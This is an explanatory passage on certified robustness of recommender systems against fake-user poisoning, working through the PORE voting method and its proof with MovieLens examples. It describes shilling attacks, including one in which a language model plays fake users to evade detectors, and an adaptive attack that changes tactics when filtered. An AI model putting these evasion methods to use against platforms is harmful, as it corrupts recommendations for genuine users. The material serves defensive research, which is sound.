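# Provable robustness certificates for recommender systems against fake users

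## How fake users change a recommendation list

A recommender system picks the few items from a platform's large catalogue that each user gets to see, such as products on Amazon or videos on YouTube and TikTok. It learns from what users clicked on or bought and how highly they rated it. Anyone can open an account and start rating, so anyone can add to the data the system learns from. An attacker who registers a batch of fake users and chooses their ratings carefully can change the recommendations that real users get. Researchers call this poisoning because the attacker corrupts the training data without touching the system itself, and many also call it a "shilling attack". A robustness certificate is a proof that the damage from such an attack cannot exceed a certain limit. What counts as damage depends on how the system turns ratings into recommendations.

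### From ratings to a list

A recommender system works from a rating matrix, a table with one row for each of the *n* users and one column for each of the *m* items. The entry $M_{ui}$ is the rating that user *u* gave to item *i*, typically a whole number from 1 to 5, or 0 if *u* has not rated *i*. Most entries are 0. In MovieLens-100k, a public collection of film ratings and a standard benchmark in this field, 943 users rated an average of 106 of the 1,682 films, so about 94% of the entries are 0. If a platform has no star ratings, the table holds a 1 for every click or purchase and a 0 everywhere else.

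The system uses this table to make a top-N list for each user, which contains the N items it ranks highest among those the user has not rated yet. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, write $\mathcal{A}(M, u)$ for the list that an algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ gives to user *u* after training on the matrix *M*. Because the algorithm trains on all of *M*, not just the row of user *u*, other users' ratings affect that user's list, and an attacker can exploit this.

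Item-based recommendation, the simpler of two common algorithms, compares the columns of the rating matrix. It treats two items as similar if the same people rated both and gave them similar ratings, and it predicts a user's missing rating from that user's ratings of similar items. It scales well, and companies including Amazon have deployed it widely.

Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR) compares nothing directly. It gives every user *u* and every item *i* a vector of numbers, a few dozen long, and scores the pair by the inner product of the two vectors, $\hat{y}_{ui}$. The vectors start out random and training adjusts them. For this the algorithm works through triples (*u*, *i*, *j*), where *i* is an item that user *u* has interacted with and *j* is one that *u* has not, and minimises a loss that Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack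 on Recommender Systems*, write as

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{(u,i,j)} -\log \sigma(\hat{y}_{ui} - \hat{y}_{uj}) + \lambda \lVert\Theta\rVert^2 .$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the last term keeps the vectors (together, $\Theta$) from growing too large. The loss for each triple depends on the gap between the two scores. If *i* and *j* score the same, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if *i* leads by 2 and rises to 2.13 if *i* trails by 2. Training therefore pushes items that people chose above items they did not, without fitting any particular rating. Jia and colleagues used BPR in their experiments because it had outperformed more elaborate neural models in benchmarks that Microsoft published.

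In both algorithms, a fake user affects other users' recommendations through the items. In item-based recommendation, the fake user's row adds an entry to every item's column, which changes the similarities between items. In BPR, the fake user adds triples to the sum, and because all users share one set of item vectors, adjusting a vector to fit the fake user changes it for everyone.

### One fake user among four

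Jia and colleagues illustrate this in their talk slides with four genuine users, five items and recommendation lists of one item each. The fifth row represents the fake user.

| User | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Top item before | Top item after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | item 5 | **item 4** |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | item 5 | item 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 4 | item 1 | **item 2** |
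| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | item 3 | item 3 |
| 5 (fake) | 0 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0 | – | – |

Users 1 and 3 get a different recommendation, although their own rows did not change. The fake user rated both of the newly recommended items, 4 and 2, highly.

The slides don't name the algorithm, but a hand calculation using a simple version of item-based recommendation comes close. In this version, the similarity of two items is the cosine of their columns (the sum of the entry-by-entry products, divided by the product of the two columns' lengths). An unrated item's score is the sum of similarity times rating over all the items the user rated. Before the attack, items 2 and 4 have similarity 0 because nobody rated both. The fake user rates both, which raises their similarity to 0.65. User 1 gave item 2 a rating of 4, so item 4's score for user 1 rises from 2.9 to 5.6. Item 5's score falls from 5.2 to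 4.6 because the fake user's ratings increase the lengths of columns 2 and 3 without adding any overlap with item 5.

User 3's recommendation changes mostly because the link between items 2 and 3 strengthens from 0.52 to 0.67. This helps to raise item 2's score from 3.8 to 4.9, above item 1's, which drops from 4.9 to 4.5. User 4's top item is still item 3. The two switches match the slides, and only user 2's result differs, with item 2 on top both before and after. Jia and colleagues must therefore have had another algorithm or variant in mind.

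One fake account in five is an unrealistically large share, so the example shows the mechanism but not how large its effect would be on a real platform.

### What counts as damage

Showing that fake users made a list worse requires a measure of its quality. Researchers usually hide some of each user's ratings from the system and check whether the hidden items appear in the list. Jia and colleagues train on 75% of each user's ratings and use the remaining rated items as that user's test items. Precision at N is the share of the N recommended items that are test items. Recall at N is the share of the test items that appear in the list. F1 at N is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or twice the number of test items in the list divided by the sum of N and the total number of test items.

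Suppose a user has 8 test items and the system recommends 10 items, 4 of them hits. Precision is 4/10 = 0.40, recall is 4/8 = 0.50 and F1 is 8/18 = 0.44. If fake users push one of the four hits out of the list, these fall to 0.30, 0.375 and 0.33. Even without an attack, a user with only 4 test items can never have precision above 0.40 on a list of 10. Low absolute values are therefore normal in this literature, and the size of the drop under attack matters more than the values themselves.

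An untargeted attack tries to worsen these numbers in general, perhaps to hurt a competitor's platform, and the attacker does not care which items replace the good ones. A promotion attack tries to put one chosen item, or a handful, into as many lists as possible. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, call this a "push" attack and call an attack that drives an item down a "nuke" attack. They write that a fake profile for such an attack usually gives the target item an extreme rating and also rates other items, either to make the account look ordinary or to link the target to things people already like.

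A promotion attack needs only one slot in each list, and the item it displaces may well not have been a hit, in which case precision, recall and F1 do not change. In *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion*, Qiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) promoted popular films on two MovieLens data sets and found that the system's general hit ratio over lists of 50 changed by less than 0.01, rising on one data set and falling on the other. A platform that monitored only overall accuracy would not have noticed the attack. Studies of promotion therefore report a different hit ratio, the share of genuine users whose list contains a promoted item.

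### How much sixty accounts can do

In an April 2026 experiment, *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used fake users to try to promote five randomly chosen films in MovieLens-1M, a collection of film ratings. The researchers kept only the five-star ratings as positive signals, which left 6,014 users and 3,232 films. They then added about 60 fake users, equal to 1% of the genuine ones, and limited each to 38 films, the average for a genuine user.

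The attacker in Xie and colleagues' work can see the genuine users' data but not the platform's algorithm, so the attacker trains a stand-in model on the genuine and fake data together, checks how far the five films have risen, adjusts the fake profiles to raise them further, and repeats. Earlier attacks worked this way too, but Xie and colleagues noticed that the resulting profiles fit the stand-in too closely and work less well against other algorithms. In every round, they therefore shift the stand-in's parameters slightly in the direction that hurts the attack most, and optimise the profiles against the shifted model.

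When the attack was on BPR, 2.94% of genuine users had at least one of the five target films in their top 20 beforehand. Fake users who rated the targets plus random films raised this only to 2.96%. The best of the earlier optimised attacks raised it to 3.44%, and the best attack with the new technique to 4.48%, averaged over ten runs. The 4.48% figure is about half again as high as the rate before the attack, or roughly 90 more people out of 6,014.

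The effect is modest in absolute terms, and the 4.48% figure doesn't support the claim that a few fake accounts can make a recommender do whatever they like. The differences between attacks are more informative. Each attack used the same number of accounts and the same limit on their ratings, yet the damage went from nil to half as much again solely because the ratings were better chosen. Nobody knows whether 4.48% is the most that sixty accounts can do, because an experiment with a particular attack can only show that the worst case is at least this bad.

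### Why defences get stuck

The survey *Robust Recommender System* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2023) sorts defences against malicious users into fraudster detection, adversarial training and training with a formal guarantee. Detection and adversarial training are empirical defences, meaning that the evidence for them consists of tests against known attacks.

Detection methods try to identify fake users, then remove them or give their ratings less weight. They rely on statistical differences between fake and genuine users. One classic measure is how far an account's ratings are from the average ratings of the same items. An attacker who knows about this check can rate all the camouflage items close to their averages, leaving a single extreme rating among a few dozen ordinary ones. Gu and colleagues use this older attack as a baseline in their experiments. In their own attack, a language model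 plays the fake users, choosing and rating items in character. Both detectors they tested did worse on these accounts than on any others.

Qiao and colleagues measured how far genuine and fake users on MovieLens-100k lie from the centre of the genuine population. The average distance was 1.63 for genuine users and 1.13 for fake ones, so a detector that removes outliers would have removed genuine users first. The distances of the fakes also varied far less (a variance of 0.03 against 0.35), so a defender could look for accounts that are suspiciously average, but the next attacker would then spread the fakes out. The exact values deserve little weight because 1% of this data set is only about nine accounts.

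Mistakes of this kind do harm even when there is no attack. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* that many detectors need either fixed assumptions about the attack or labelled examples of it. They add that an attack that departs from the expected pattern can go undetected, while genuine users are harmed by being misclassified.

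Robust training, the other family of empirical defences, leaves the fake users in the data and tries to learn well in spite of them. In its most common form, adversarial training, the system minimises both its ordinary loss and the loss after a small shift of the user and item vectors in the most harmful direction. This should help if poisoned ratings affect the vectors in much the same way. An advantage over detection is that the method doesn't need a description of what fake users look like. But the designer chooses the size of the shift, and the method doesn't relate that size to a number of accounts, so it can't show, for example, that sixty fake users are harmless and a hundred are not. An attacker who knows the training procedure can also run it in place of the stand-in model used by Xie and colleagues, and search for ratings that still work after this training.

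Attackers do not need to know the defence in advance if they can watch its effects. In September 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published an attack that tracks what happens to its fake accounts and slows down or changes tactics when the platform seems to be filtering them.

Jia and colleagues describe the history of attacks and defences as a cat-and-mouse game, in which each empirical defence works against existing attacks until somebody designs a new one to get around it. More testing does not end the game, because a test covers only the ratings that somebody thought of, and the attacker can choose others. Testing every possibility is infeasible because, with 1,682 films and six possible entries for each, a single fake user's ratings can take $6^{1682}$ forms. The game would end with a proof that covers all of these forms and guarantees that, as long as the number of fake users stays within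 a set limit, at least a given number of items remain in a particular user's list, even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence.

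## What a certificate promises, and against whom

PORE, Jia and colleagues' method, turns an existing recommender into one with a certificate by training many copies on random samples of users and combining their recommendations by vote. The certificate holds against a strong attacker who knows every genuine user's ratings, the algorithm and its parameters, and can have each fake user rate the entire catalogue with any scores the system accepts. The only limits are that the attacker can register at most *e* fake users and cannot change genuine users' ratings.

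Jia and colleagues limit the number of fake accounts because registering and maintaining them takes resources. They don't limit the number of ratings per account, which favors the attacker. A fake user in MovieLens-100k could rate all 1,682 films, about 16 times as many as the average genuine user, and ten such accounts would add 16,820 ratings to the existing 100,000 or so. Jia and colleagues admit that any platform would notice such accounts. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) therefore caps the number of ratings per fake user. However, leaving ratings uncapped avoids having to decide what a plausible fake profile looks like, a question that detection methods fail to answer.

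### The definition

Let $\mathcal{U}$ be the set of genuine users, $\mathcal{V}$ the set of fake users, $I$ the set of items and $\mathcal{R}$ the set of possible entries in the rating matrix, including 0. The matrices that an attacker can produce from a clean matrix $M$ are

$$\mathcal{L}(M,e)=\{M' \mid M'_{ui}=M_{ui},\ M'_{vi}\in\mathcal{R}\ \ \text{for all } u\in\mathcal{U},\ v\in\mathcal{V},\ i\in I\},\qquad |\mathcal{V}|\le e .$$

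The first condition leaves every genuine row unchanged, and the second lets the added rows contain anything. Every attack with at most *e* fake users, including ones nobody has thought of yet, produces one of these matrices.

Now take one genuine user *u* and some set of items $I_u$. Jia and colleagues call an algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ (*e*, *r*)-provably robust for this user if

$$\min_{M'\in\mathcal{L}(M,e)} |I_u\cap\mathcal{A}(M',u)|\ \ge\ r .$$

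The certificate guarantees that if an attacker adds up to *e* rows to this table, with any contents, and the recommender is trained on the result, this user's new list will include at least *r* items from the chosen set. The guarantee holds even though the attacker chooses the rows after *r* is fixed and with full knowledge of the system.

The guarantee covers how many items remain but not which ones. One attack might remove item A and leave item B, and another might do the reverse. The guaranteed number never rises as *e* grows, because a larger budget includes every attack that a smaller one allows. A guarantee of *r* = 0 is empty because it holds for any recommender.

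Robustness is much harder to prove than to disprove, as the earlier example with four genuine users and one-item lists shows. One fake user replaced user 1's recommendation, so no certificate with *e* = 1 and *r* = 1 can exist for user 1's original list. The same attack left user 2's recommendation unchanged, but a certificate for user 2 would have to cover every row that a fake user could submit. With five items and six possible entries for each, there are $6^5 = 7{,}776$ such rows. A computer could try them all, but a real catalogue would have too many.

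### Which items the certificate protects

The definition works for any set $I_u$, and the choice of set determines what the certificate guarantees. If $I_u$ is the list the system recommended before the attack, the certificate bounds how much that list can change, since at least *r* of its N items stay and at most N − *r* change. If $I_u$ is the set of test items, the certificate bounds accuracy, since the attacked list still contains at least *r* hits.

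Neither of these guarantees implies the other. Suppose a user has 8 test items, and 4 of them appear in a list of 10 recommendations. An attacker could replace the whole list with the other 4 test items and 6 irrelevant films. Precision would still be 0.40, even though none of the original recommendations remained. Conversely, suppose a certificate guarantees that 7 of the 10 original items stay. The 3 that go might all be hits, so the certificate guarantees only 1 of the 4 original hits. A certificate computed directly for the test items might guarantee more hits.

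A platform can compute a certificate of change for any user, since this certificate requires only the user's current list. A certificate of accuracy requires hidden ratings and is only as meaningful as those ratings. Jia and colleagues count every hidden film the user rated as a test item, whether the user gave it five stars or one. They use these test items in all their experiments, so their published figures bound accuracy but not how much the lists could change.

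### Certified precision, recall and F1

Let *E* be the user's set of test items and *h* the number of them in the attacked list. Then precision is *h*/N, recall is *h*/|*E*| and F1 is 2*h*/(|*E*| + N).

Fake users can change *h* but not N, which the platform sets, or |*E*|, which comes from the genuine user's own ratings. Precision, recall and F1 all increase with *h*, so a lower bound on *h* gives a lower bound on each. If the certificate guarantees *h* ≥ *r*, certified precision is *r*/N, certified recall is *r*/|*E*| and certified F1 is 2*r*/(|*E*| + N).

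An average MovieLens-100k user has 106 ratings, with about 80 used for training and 26 for testing. Suppose such a user gets 5 hits in a list of 10 before any attack, and the certificate gives *r* = 3 for some number of fake users.

| Measure | Before the attack | Guaranteed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 5/10 = 0.50 | 3/10 = 0.30 |
| Recall | 5/26 = 0.19 | 3/26 = 0.12 |
| F1 | 10/36 = 0.28 | 6/36 = 0.17 |

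The recall figures look poor mostly because ten slots can't hold 26 items, so even a perfect list would reach only 10/26, or 0.38. The right-hand column gives lower bounds, and a real attack with that many accounts may well leave all five hits in place.

### Steady accuracy, different lists

Less extreme versions of the invented user who kept a precision of 0.40 while losing the whole list occur in experiments. In *The Role of Fake Users in Sequential Recommender Systems*, Betello (2024) studied recommenders that predict a person's next choice from the order of earlier ones. He trained two neural models, SASRec and GRU4Rec, on two collections of MovieLens ratings and two of check-ins on the location app Foursquare, from New York and Tokyo. To the training data he added fake users equal to 1%, 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the data set, with histories as long as the average genuine one. Some picked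 items at random, some favoured popular items and some favoured unpopular ones. On MovieLens, a fourth kind stuck to one genre.

Betello tested each model on the last item in every genuine user's history. One of his measures was NDCG, which is higher the nearer the correct item is to the top of the list. It stayed fairly steady as the number of fake users grew, declining slowly in some settings and improving a little in others. He also compared each user's list with the one from a model trained without fake users, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. On MovieLens-1M the index was about 0.35, which for two lists of ten means roughly five items in common. On the Tokyo check-ins it was close to 0, so the lists shared almost no items. SASRec's lists on MovieLens-100k, by contrast, changed little.

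These fake users were not even designed to do damage. But up to a fifth of the data set is a lot of accounts, and they may not have caused all of the change. Neural models start from random values, so training twice on identical data can produce different recommendation lists, and Betello reports no control for this.

In *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations*, Oh, Ustun and colleagues (2022) controlled for randomness in training. They trained each model twice with the same random seed and starting values, so that identical data would have given identical lists, and changed one interaction of one user between the two runs. Their data sets contained between 134,489 and 1,293,103 interactions. They compared complete rankings using rank-biased overlap, which gives the top places more weight and is 1 for identical rankings and about 0.5 for two random ones.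 After one randomly chosen interaction was deleted, most values lay between 0.75 and 0.95, and some fell below 0.6. Recall at 10 changed by at most 0.0032 in any of the four models they compared.

Oh and colleagues give two reasons. A small change early in training shifts the model's parameters, and every later update builds on that shift. Training also rewards the model only for placing the correct next item near the top, so the order of the other items is loosely determined and easy to disturb. Accuracy measures depend only on the correct item's rank, so nearly all of this movement can occur even when certified accuracy is good. A platform that wants to protect the lists themselves therefore has to certify the lists.

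### Altered inputs are another problem

An earlier certificate for recommenders covers a different attack. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Discrete Adversarial Perturbations for Factorization Machines*, start from a model that has finished training. A factorization machine takes a vector *x* of zeros and ones, which encodes such things as the user, the item's brand and the items in the user's history, and computes the score

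$$f(x)=w_0+\sum_i w_i x_i+\sum_i\sum_{j\ge i}\langle v_i,v_j\rangle\,x_i x_j .$$

The weights $w_i$ and vectors $v_i$ come from training. The model assigns the example label 1 if the score is positive and label −1 otherwise. The attacker can add at most *q* items to the history in this one input, and the certificate proves that no such addition can change the predicted label.

For the proof, Liu and colleagues bound how far the additions can move the score towards the other label, and they split this movement into two parts. The first part comes from each added item interacting with what is already in the input. These effects are independent of one another, so finding the worst *q* items is easy. The second part comes from the added items interacting with each other. Finding the worst combination is an NP-complete problem, for which nobody knows a fast exact method, so they pick the worst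 entries from the table of pairwise interactions, even if no set of *q* items could produce all of them at once. In their small example with three additions, the true worst case is 8 and this shortcut gives 12. The shortcut can overestimate the movement but never underestimate it, so some predictions that are in fact safe will not get a certificate.

On a data set of Amazon reviews, Liu and colleagues could certify the ordinary model's predictions against 1.81 added items on average, with an accuracy of 74.6%. Training against the worst-case bound raised the average to 7.44 items and lowered accuracy to 73.5%. When they searched for harmful additions to the input of ordinary models, three items were enough to change the label in 54% of cases.

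This certificate doesn't cover fake users, because its bound uses particular values of $w$ and $v$, which fake users change the next time the system trains. A prediction certified against seven added items could then flip with no change to the user's own history. PORE's definition holds the genuine user's row fixed, so it excludes the additions that Liu and colleagues guard against. The two certificates also protect different outputs. Two items can keep their labels but swap places in the ranking, so certifying the labels doesn't certify the top-N list.

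### Attacks outside the certificate

PORE's certificate doesn't apply if somebody takes over an existing account, because $\mathcal{L}(M,e)$ keeps genuine rows fixed and the budget of *e* covers only added rows. Oh and colleagues tested edits to genuine histories. They looked for an interaction with many later interactions by the same user or with the same item, because changing it affects more of the training that follows. Replacing it with an unpopular item lowered the rank-biased overlap of one model on Foursquare to 0.52, hardly better than two random rankings, whereas a random replacement left it at 0.95. Their models depend heavily on the order of events, so the result doesn't carry over directly to PORE's experiments, but it is a good reason to consider hijacked accounts separately from fake users.

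Jia and colleagues require a clean rating matrix to start from, but a real platform can't be sure that its matrix contains no fake accounts. The mathematics treats the existing rows of $M$ as fixed, whether they came from real or fake users. A certificate for the test items therefore still bounds accuracy after *e* further accounts join, as long as the existing ones don't change their ratings. A certificate for the current list, however, would protect recommendations that the earlier fakes had already distorted.

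Promotion is a bigger gap. A guarantee that 9 of 10 items stay is strong by the standards of this field, but it still allows an attacker to put the same product in the tenth slot of every user's list. Only a guarantee of *r* = N for the original list would rule this out. Jia and colleagues say that their work concerns untargeted attacks. They leave to future research the guarantee they would want against promotion, an upper bound on the number of genuine users who see the target item. Promotion can work with very few fake accounts. *IndirectAD* (2025) uses a second item as a bridge between the target item and the users it is meant to reach. It reports greater exposure for the target when fake users make up as little as 0.05% of all users, which is three accounts in a data set the size of MovieLens-1M (6,040 users).

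The certificate also guarantees nothing about attacks with more than *e* fake users, though such attacks won't necessarily succeed. A certificate for ten fake users, for example, doesn't cover the attack with sixty accounts described earlier. A platform can compute *r* for many values of *e* to see how quickly the guarantee shrinks, but it still has to guess how many accounts an attacker would pay for. Jia and colleagues note that *r* may drop to 0 when the share of fake users is large, such as 49%.

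### What an average can hide

The (*e*, *r*) definition applies to one user at a time, but published results are averages over all genuine users. With lists of ten, an average certified precision of 0.10 could mean that every user has *r* = 1, or that one user in ten has *r* = 10 and the other nine have no guarantee.

Lai and colleagues ran PORE on MovieLens-100k with lists of ten items and reported the averages in the second column below. Multiplying by ten gives the average *r*. Since *r* is a whole number, it is at least 1 for every user with a guarantee and 0 for everyone else, so the share of users with a guarantee can't be larger than the average *r*.

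| Fake users | Average certified precision | Average *r* | Users with *r* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.056 | 0.56 | at least 44% |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.38 | at least 62% |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.15 | at least 85% |

The true shares are higher if some users have *r* = 2 or more. With ten fake users, at least 85% of people on this platform would have no certified hit, so the platform couldn't truthfully tell an arbitrary user that the certificate protects them. An attacker couldn't necessarily ruin these people's lists, though. Some had no hits to begin with, and for others the proof may be too weak to show that their hits are safe.

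Research on image classifiers ran into the same problem. A certificate for an image classifier gives each image a radius within which no change to the image can alter the predicted label, and papers usually compared methods by their average radius. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proved that a classifier that always predicts the same label can achieve an arbitrarily large average, given enough computation. It also found that training methods had raised the average by improving on easy images while getting worse on hard ones. The distortion is more limited in recommendation because *r* never exceeds N, so a few well-protected users can't raise the average without limit. But designers have a similar incentive, since they can raise the average by adding guarantees for users who already have some.

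Actual damage is also uneven across users. *Improving the Shortest Plank* (2024), which proposes giving vulnerable users stronger protection during training, notes that an attack may affect only a minority of users. When Oh and colleagues changed their carefully chosen interaction, recommendation lists changed most for the users whose recommendations were least accurate. These users also have the fewest hits to certify. Sun and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the whole distribution of the probabilities behind their certificates. For recommenders, the equivalent would be the share of users with *r* of at least 1, at least 2 and so on, for each number of fake users.

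## Voting over random samples of users: the method and its proof

A fake user can influence only a recommender that trains on the fake user's ratings. PORE, which Jia and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2023, therefore trains each of its recommenders on a small random group of users. A recommender whose group contains no fake user makes the same recommendations as it would without the attack. The proof bounds how many recommenders can have fake users in their groups and assumes that the attacker controls all of those recommenders' votes.

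### Training and voting

The method has four steps.

1. Draw *s* different users at random from the rating matrix and keep only their rows.
2. Train a recommender on these rows, with any algorithm. This is a base recommender.
3. For each user in the sample, take the N′ items that the base recommender ranks highest. Each of them gets one vote for that user's list.
4. Repeat with new random samples, then recommend to each user the N items that got the most votes for that user. This combined system is the ensemble.

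N′ and N need not be equal. In most of their experiments, Jia and colleagues set N′ to 1 and N to 10, so each base recommender recommends one film to a user, and the ten films recommended most often form the final list. They drew 200 users per sample on MovieLens-100k and 500 on MovieLens-1M.

The proof works for any base algorithm, including a random choice among several algorithms for each sample. It does require the base recommenders to vote, with each vote counting once, however high the score behind it. The winning teams in Netflix's competition to predict film ratings instead combined many recommenders by blending their predicted ratings. If PORE averaged scores in this way, a single base recommender with a fake user in its sample could give an item a score high enough to outweigh many others.

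A user who isn't in the sample gets no recommendation from that base recommender, because many algorithms work only for users in their training data. BPR, for instance, learns a vector for each of these users and has none for anyone else.

The item probability $p_i$ is the probability that a base recommender trained on a random sample recommends item *i* to user *u*. It is also the share of base recommenders that would vote for item *i* if the platform trained one on every possible sample. The proof uses these exact probabilities. In practice, a platform trains a limited number of base recommenders and estimates the probabilities, because there are $\binom{n}{s}$ possible samples, a number with more than 200 digits for MovieLens-100k.

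A random sample contains user *u* with probability *s*/*n*, so no item probability can be larger than *s*/*n*. On MovieLens-100k this maximum is 200/943, or 0.212. A film reaches it if every base recommender whose sample contains *u* recommends the film to *u*.

### How many samples are free of fake users

With *e* fake users, the poisoned matrix has *n*′ = *n* + *e* rows. A random sample of *s* rows from it contains no fake user with probability

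$$\tau=\binom{n}{s}\bigg/\binom{n'}{s}.$$

The following values come from this formula.

| Data set and sample size | 1 fake user | 3 fake users | 10 fake users |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100k, *s* = 50 | 95% | 85% | 58% |
| MovieLens-100k, *s* = 200 | 79% | 49% | 9% |
| MovieLens-1M, *s* = 500 | 92% | 77% | 42% |

The guarantee depends on how far ahead the good items are and on how many votes the attacker can add to other items. Jia and colleagues give the intuition that a small random group is likely to contain only genuine users, which is true when there are few fake users or the groups are small compared with the platform. At their own setting for MovieLens-100k, however, ten fake users are enough to get into 91% of the samples, so this intuition alone does not explain the guarantee.

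### The votes an attacker can add

Take one genuine user *u*. Every sample that the platform could draw from the poisoned matrix is of one of three kinds:

- **Samples without *u*.** They produce no votes for this user's list. It makes no difference whether they contain fake users.
- **Samples with *u* and only genuine users.** The platform could have drawn the same samples before the attack. Their rows are unchanged, so their votes are unchanged too.
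- **Samples with *u* and at least one fake user.** These exist only because of the attack. The proof assumes the worst, namely that the attacker picks all N′ items in each of them.

The clean matrix has $\frac{s}{n}\binom{n}{s}$ samples that contain *u*, and the poisoned matrix has $\frac{s}{n'}\binom{n'}{s}$. The difference is the number of samples with both *u* and a fake user. Dividing it by $\binom{n}{s}$, the total number of clean samples, puts it on the same scale as the item probabilities:

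$$\sigma=\frac{s}{n'}\cdot\frac{\binom{n'}{s}}{\binom{n}{s}}-\frac{s}{n}.$$

So σ measures how many votes any one item can gain from the attack. For one fake user on MovieLens-100k with *s* = 200, it is 0.057. Out of every 1,000 samples of genuine users, 212 contain user *u*. Adding one fake account creates another 269 possible samples for every 1,000 original ones. All 269 contain the fake user, but only 57 also contain *u*, and the rest cannot affect *u*'s recommendations.

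Now compare an item that the certificate should protect (a wanted item) with one that could take its place (a rival). If wanted item *i* had probability $p_i$ before the attack, it keeps all those votes, and at worst gains none. A rival *j* keeps its votes and gains at most σ. Since the poisoned matrix has more possible samples, the same number of votes is a smaller share of the total, so both probabilities shrink by the factor τ:

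$$p'_i\ \ge\ \tau\,p_i,\qquad\qquad p'_j\ \le\ \tau\,(p_j+\sigma).$$

The factor is the same on both sides, so it cancels. A wanted item is certain to stay ahead of a rival if $p_i>p_j+\sigma$, which in the example above means a lead of more than 57 votes per 1,000 samples.

In the example with four genuine users and one fake user, the fake user changed user 3's recommendation from item 1 to item 2 when the system trained on all the rows together. In their slides, Jia and colleagues apply PORE to the same table with samples of two users and show four of the possible samples. User 3 appears in three of them, paired with user 1, user 2 and the fake user. The first two samples each produce a vote for item 1, and the third produces a vote for item 2. Item 1 wins by two votes to one, so the attack fails.

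The four samples in the slides are not enough for a proof because they leave out the pair of users 3 and 4. The four genuine users form six pairs, three of which include user 3. The fake user adds one more pair with user 3, so σ = 1/6. User 3 hasn't rated only items 1 and 2, so the missing pair must vote for one of them. If it votes for item 1, item 1 has three votes and item 2 has at most one, and the certificate holds for every fake user. If it votes for item 2, the attacker can force a tie at two votes each, which either item might win, so there is no certificate.

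### From votes to a guaranteed number of items

A list has N places, so a wanted item doesn't have to outrank every rival to stay in it. To find out how many wanted items are safe, Jia and colleagues use contraposition, which proves that one statement implies another by showing that if the second is false, so is the first. They suppose that an attack has succeeded and work out what must then be true of the votes.

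Let $I_u = \{\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k\}$ be the set of $k$ wanted items, in descending order of their votes before the attack. Suppose that some attack leaves fewer than $r$ of them in the list. Then items outside $I_u$ fill at least $N - r + 1$ of the places, and at least one of $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_r$ is missing. The missing item still has all its original votes, which is at least as many as $\mu_r$ had. Every item in the list from outside $I_u$ must have at least as many votes as the missing item, since otherwise the missing item would be in the list instead.

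A successful attack must therefore raise at least N − *r* + 1 rivals to the original vote count of $\mu_r$. If the attacker doesn't have enough votes to do this, at least *r* wanted items remain. For example, to guarantee three wanted items in a list of ten, the proof must show that the attacker can't raise eight rivals to the original vote count of the third wanted item.

The attacker's easiest choice is the set of N − *r* + 1 rivals that had the most votes to begin with. Call the weakest of these $\nu_1$. It can gain at most σ, so *r* items are safe if

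$$p_{\mu_r}>p_{\nu_1}+\sigma .$$

This is already a valid certificate, but it is weak because it allows the attacker to give all the new votes to one rival and then give the same votes to another.

### Rivals have to share the new votes

Each base recommender recommends only N′ items to a user, so when N′ = 1 it can vote for at most one rival. The rivals' combined gain is at most N′σ, however many rivals there are.

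Suppose *c* rivals had item probabilities that added up to *S* before the attack. Afterwards, on the same scale, they have at most *S* + N′σ between them. The weakest of them can't have more than the average, so it has at most

$$\frac{S+N'\sigma}{c}.$$

A hypothetical user of MovieLens-100k shows how much this helps. In this example, N = 10, N′ = 1, there is one fake user, and vote counts are per 1,000 samples of genuine users. The hypothetical user is in 212 of these samples, which gives 212 votes in total. Four wanted films get 60, 40, 20 and 10 votes, and ten other films get 20, 15, 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 2. All four wanted films are in the list before the attack, and the fake user adds 57 votes.

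To remove the wanted film with 20 votes, the attacker has to bring eight rivals up to at least 20. The best eight start with 20, 15, 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 and 3, so this would take 82 extra votes. The attacker has only 57, so the film is safe. To remove the wanted film with 10 votes, the attacker has to bring seven rivals up to at least 10. Four are already there and the other three need only 12 extra votes in total, so this film is not safe. The certificate for this user is therefore *r* = 3.

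The table gives each formula's limit on the weakest rival's votes. A wanted film is safe when its own votes exceed either limit.

| *r* | Votes for the *r*-th wanted film | Rivals that must catch up | Limit with each rival on its own | Limit with rivals together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 10 | 59 | 13.0 |
| 2 | 40 | 9 | 59 | 14.6 |
| 3 | 20 | 8 | 60 | 16.4 |
| 4 | 10 | 7 | 61 | 18.7 |

For the same system and attack, the proof guarantees three films when it takes the rivals together, but would guarantee only one if it took each rival separately.

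Averaging over all the rivals that must catch up doesn't always give the best limit. In the third row, the eight rivals start with 78 votes and could end with 135, an average of 16.9. But the strongest already has 20 votes, which the attacker can't transfer to the others. The other seven can reach 115 votes, an average of 16.4. The theorem therefore uses the lowest limit over all values of *c*, where each limit is computed from the *c* weakest of the rivals that must catch up.

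Sharing votes among rival items restricts the attacker less when each base recommender names more items. With N′ = 5, every new sample could support five rivals at once, so only groups of more than five give a better limit than a single rival does.

### Theorem 1

Because the exact item probabilities are unknown, the full theorem uses a lower bound $\underline{p}_i\le p_i$ for each wanted item and an upper bound $\overline{p}_j\ge p_j$ for each rival. These bounds can only make the guarantee more conservative.

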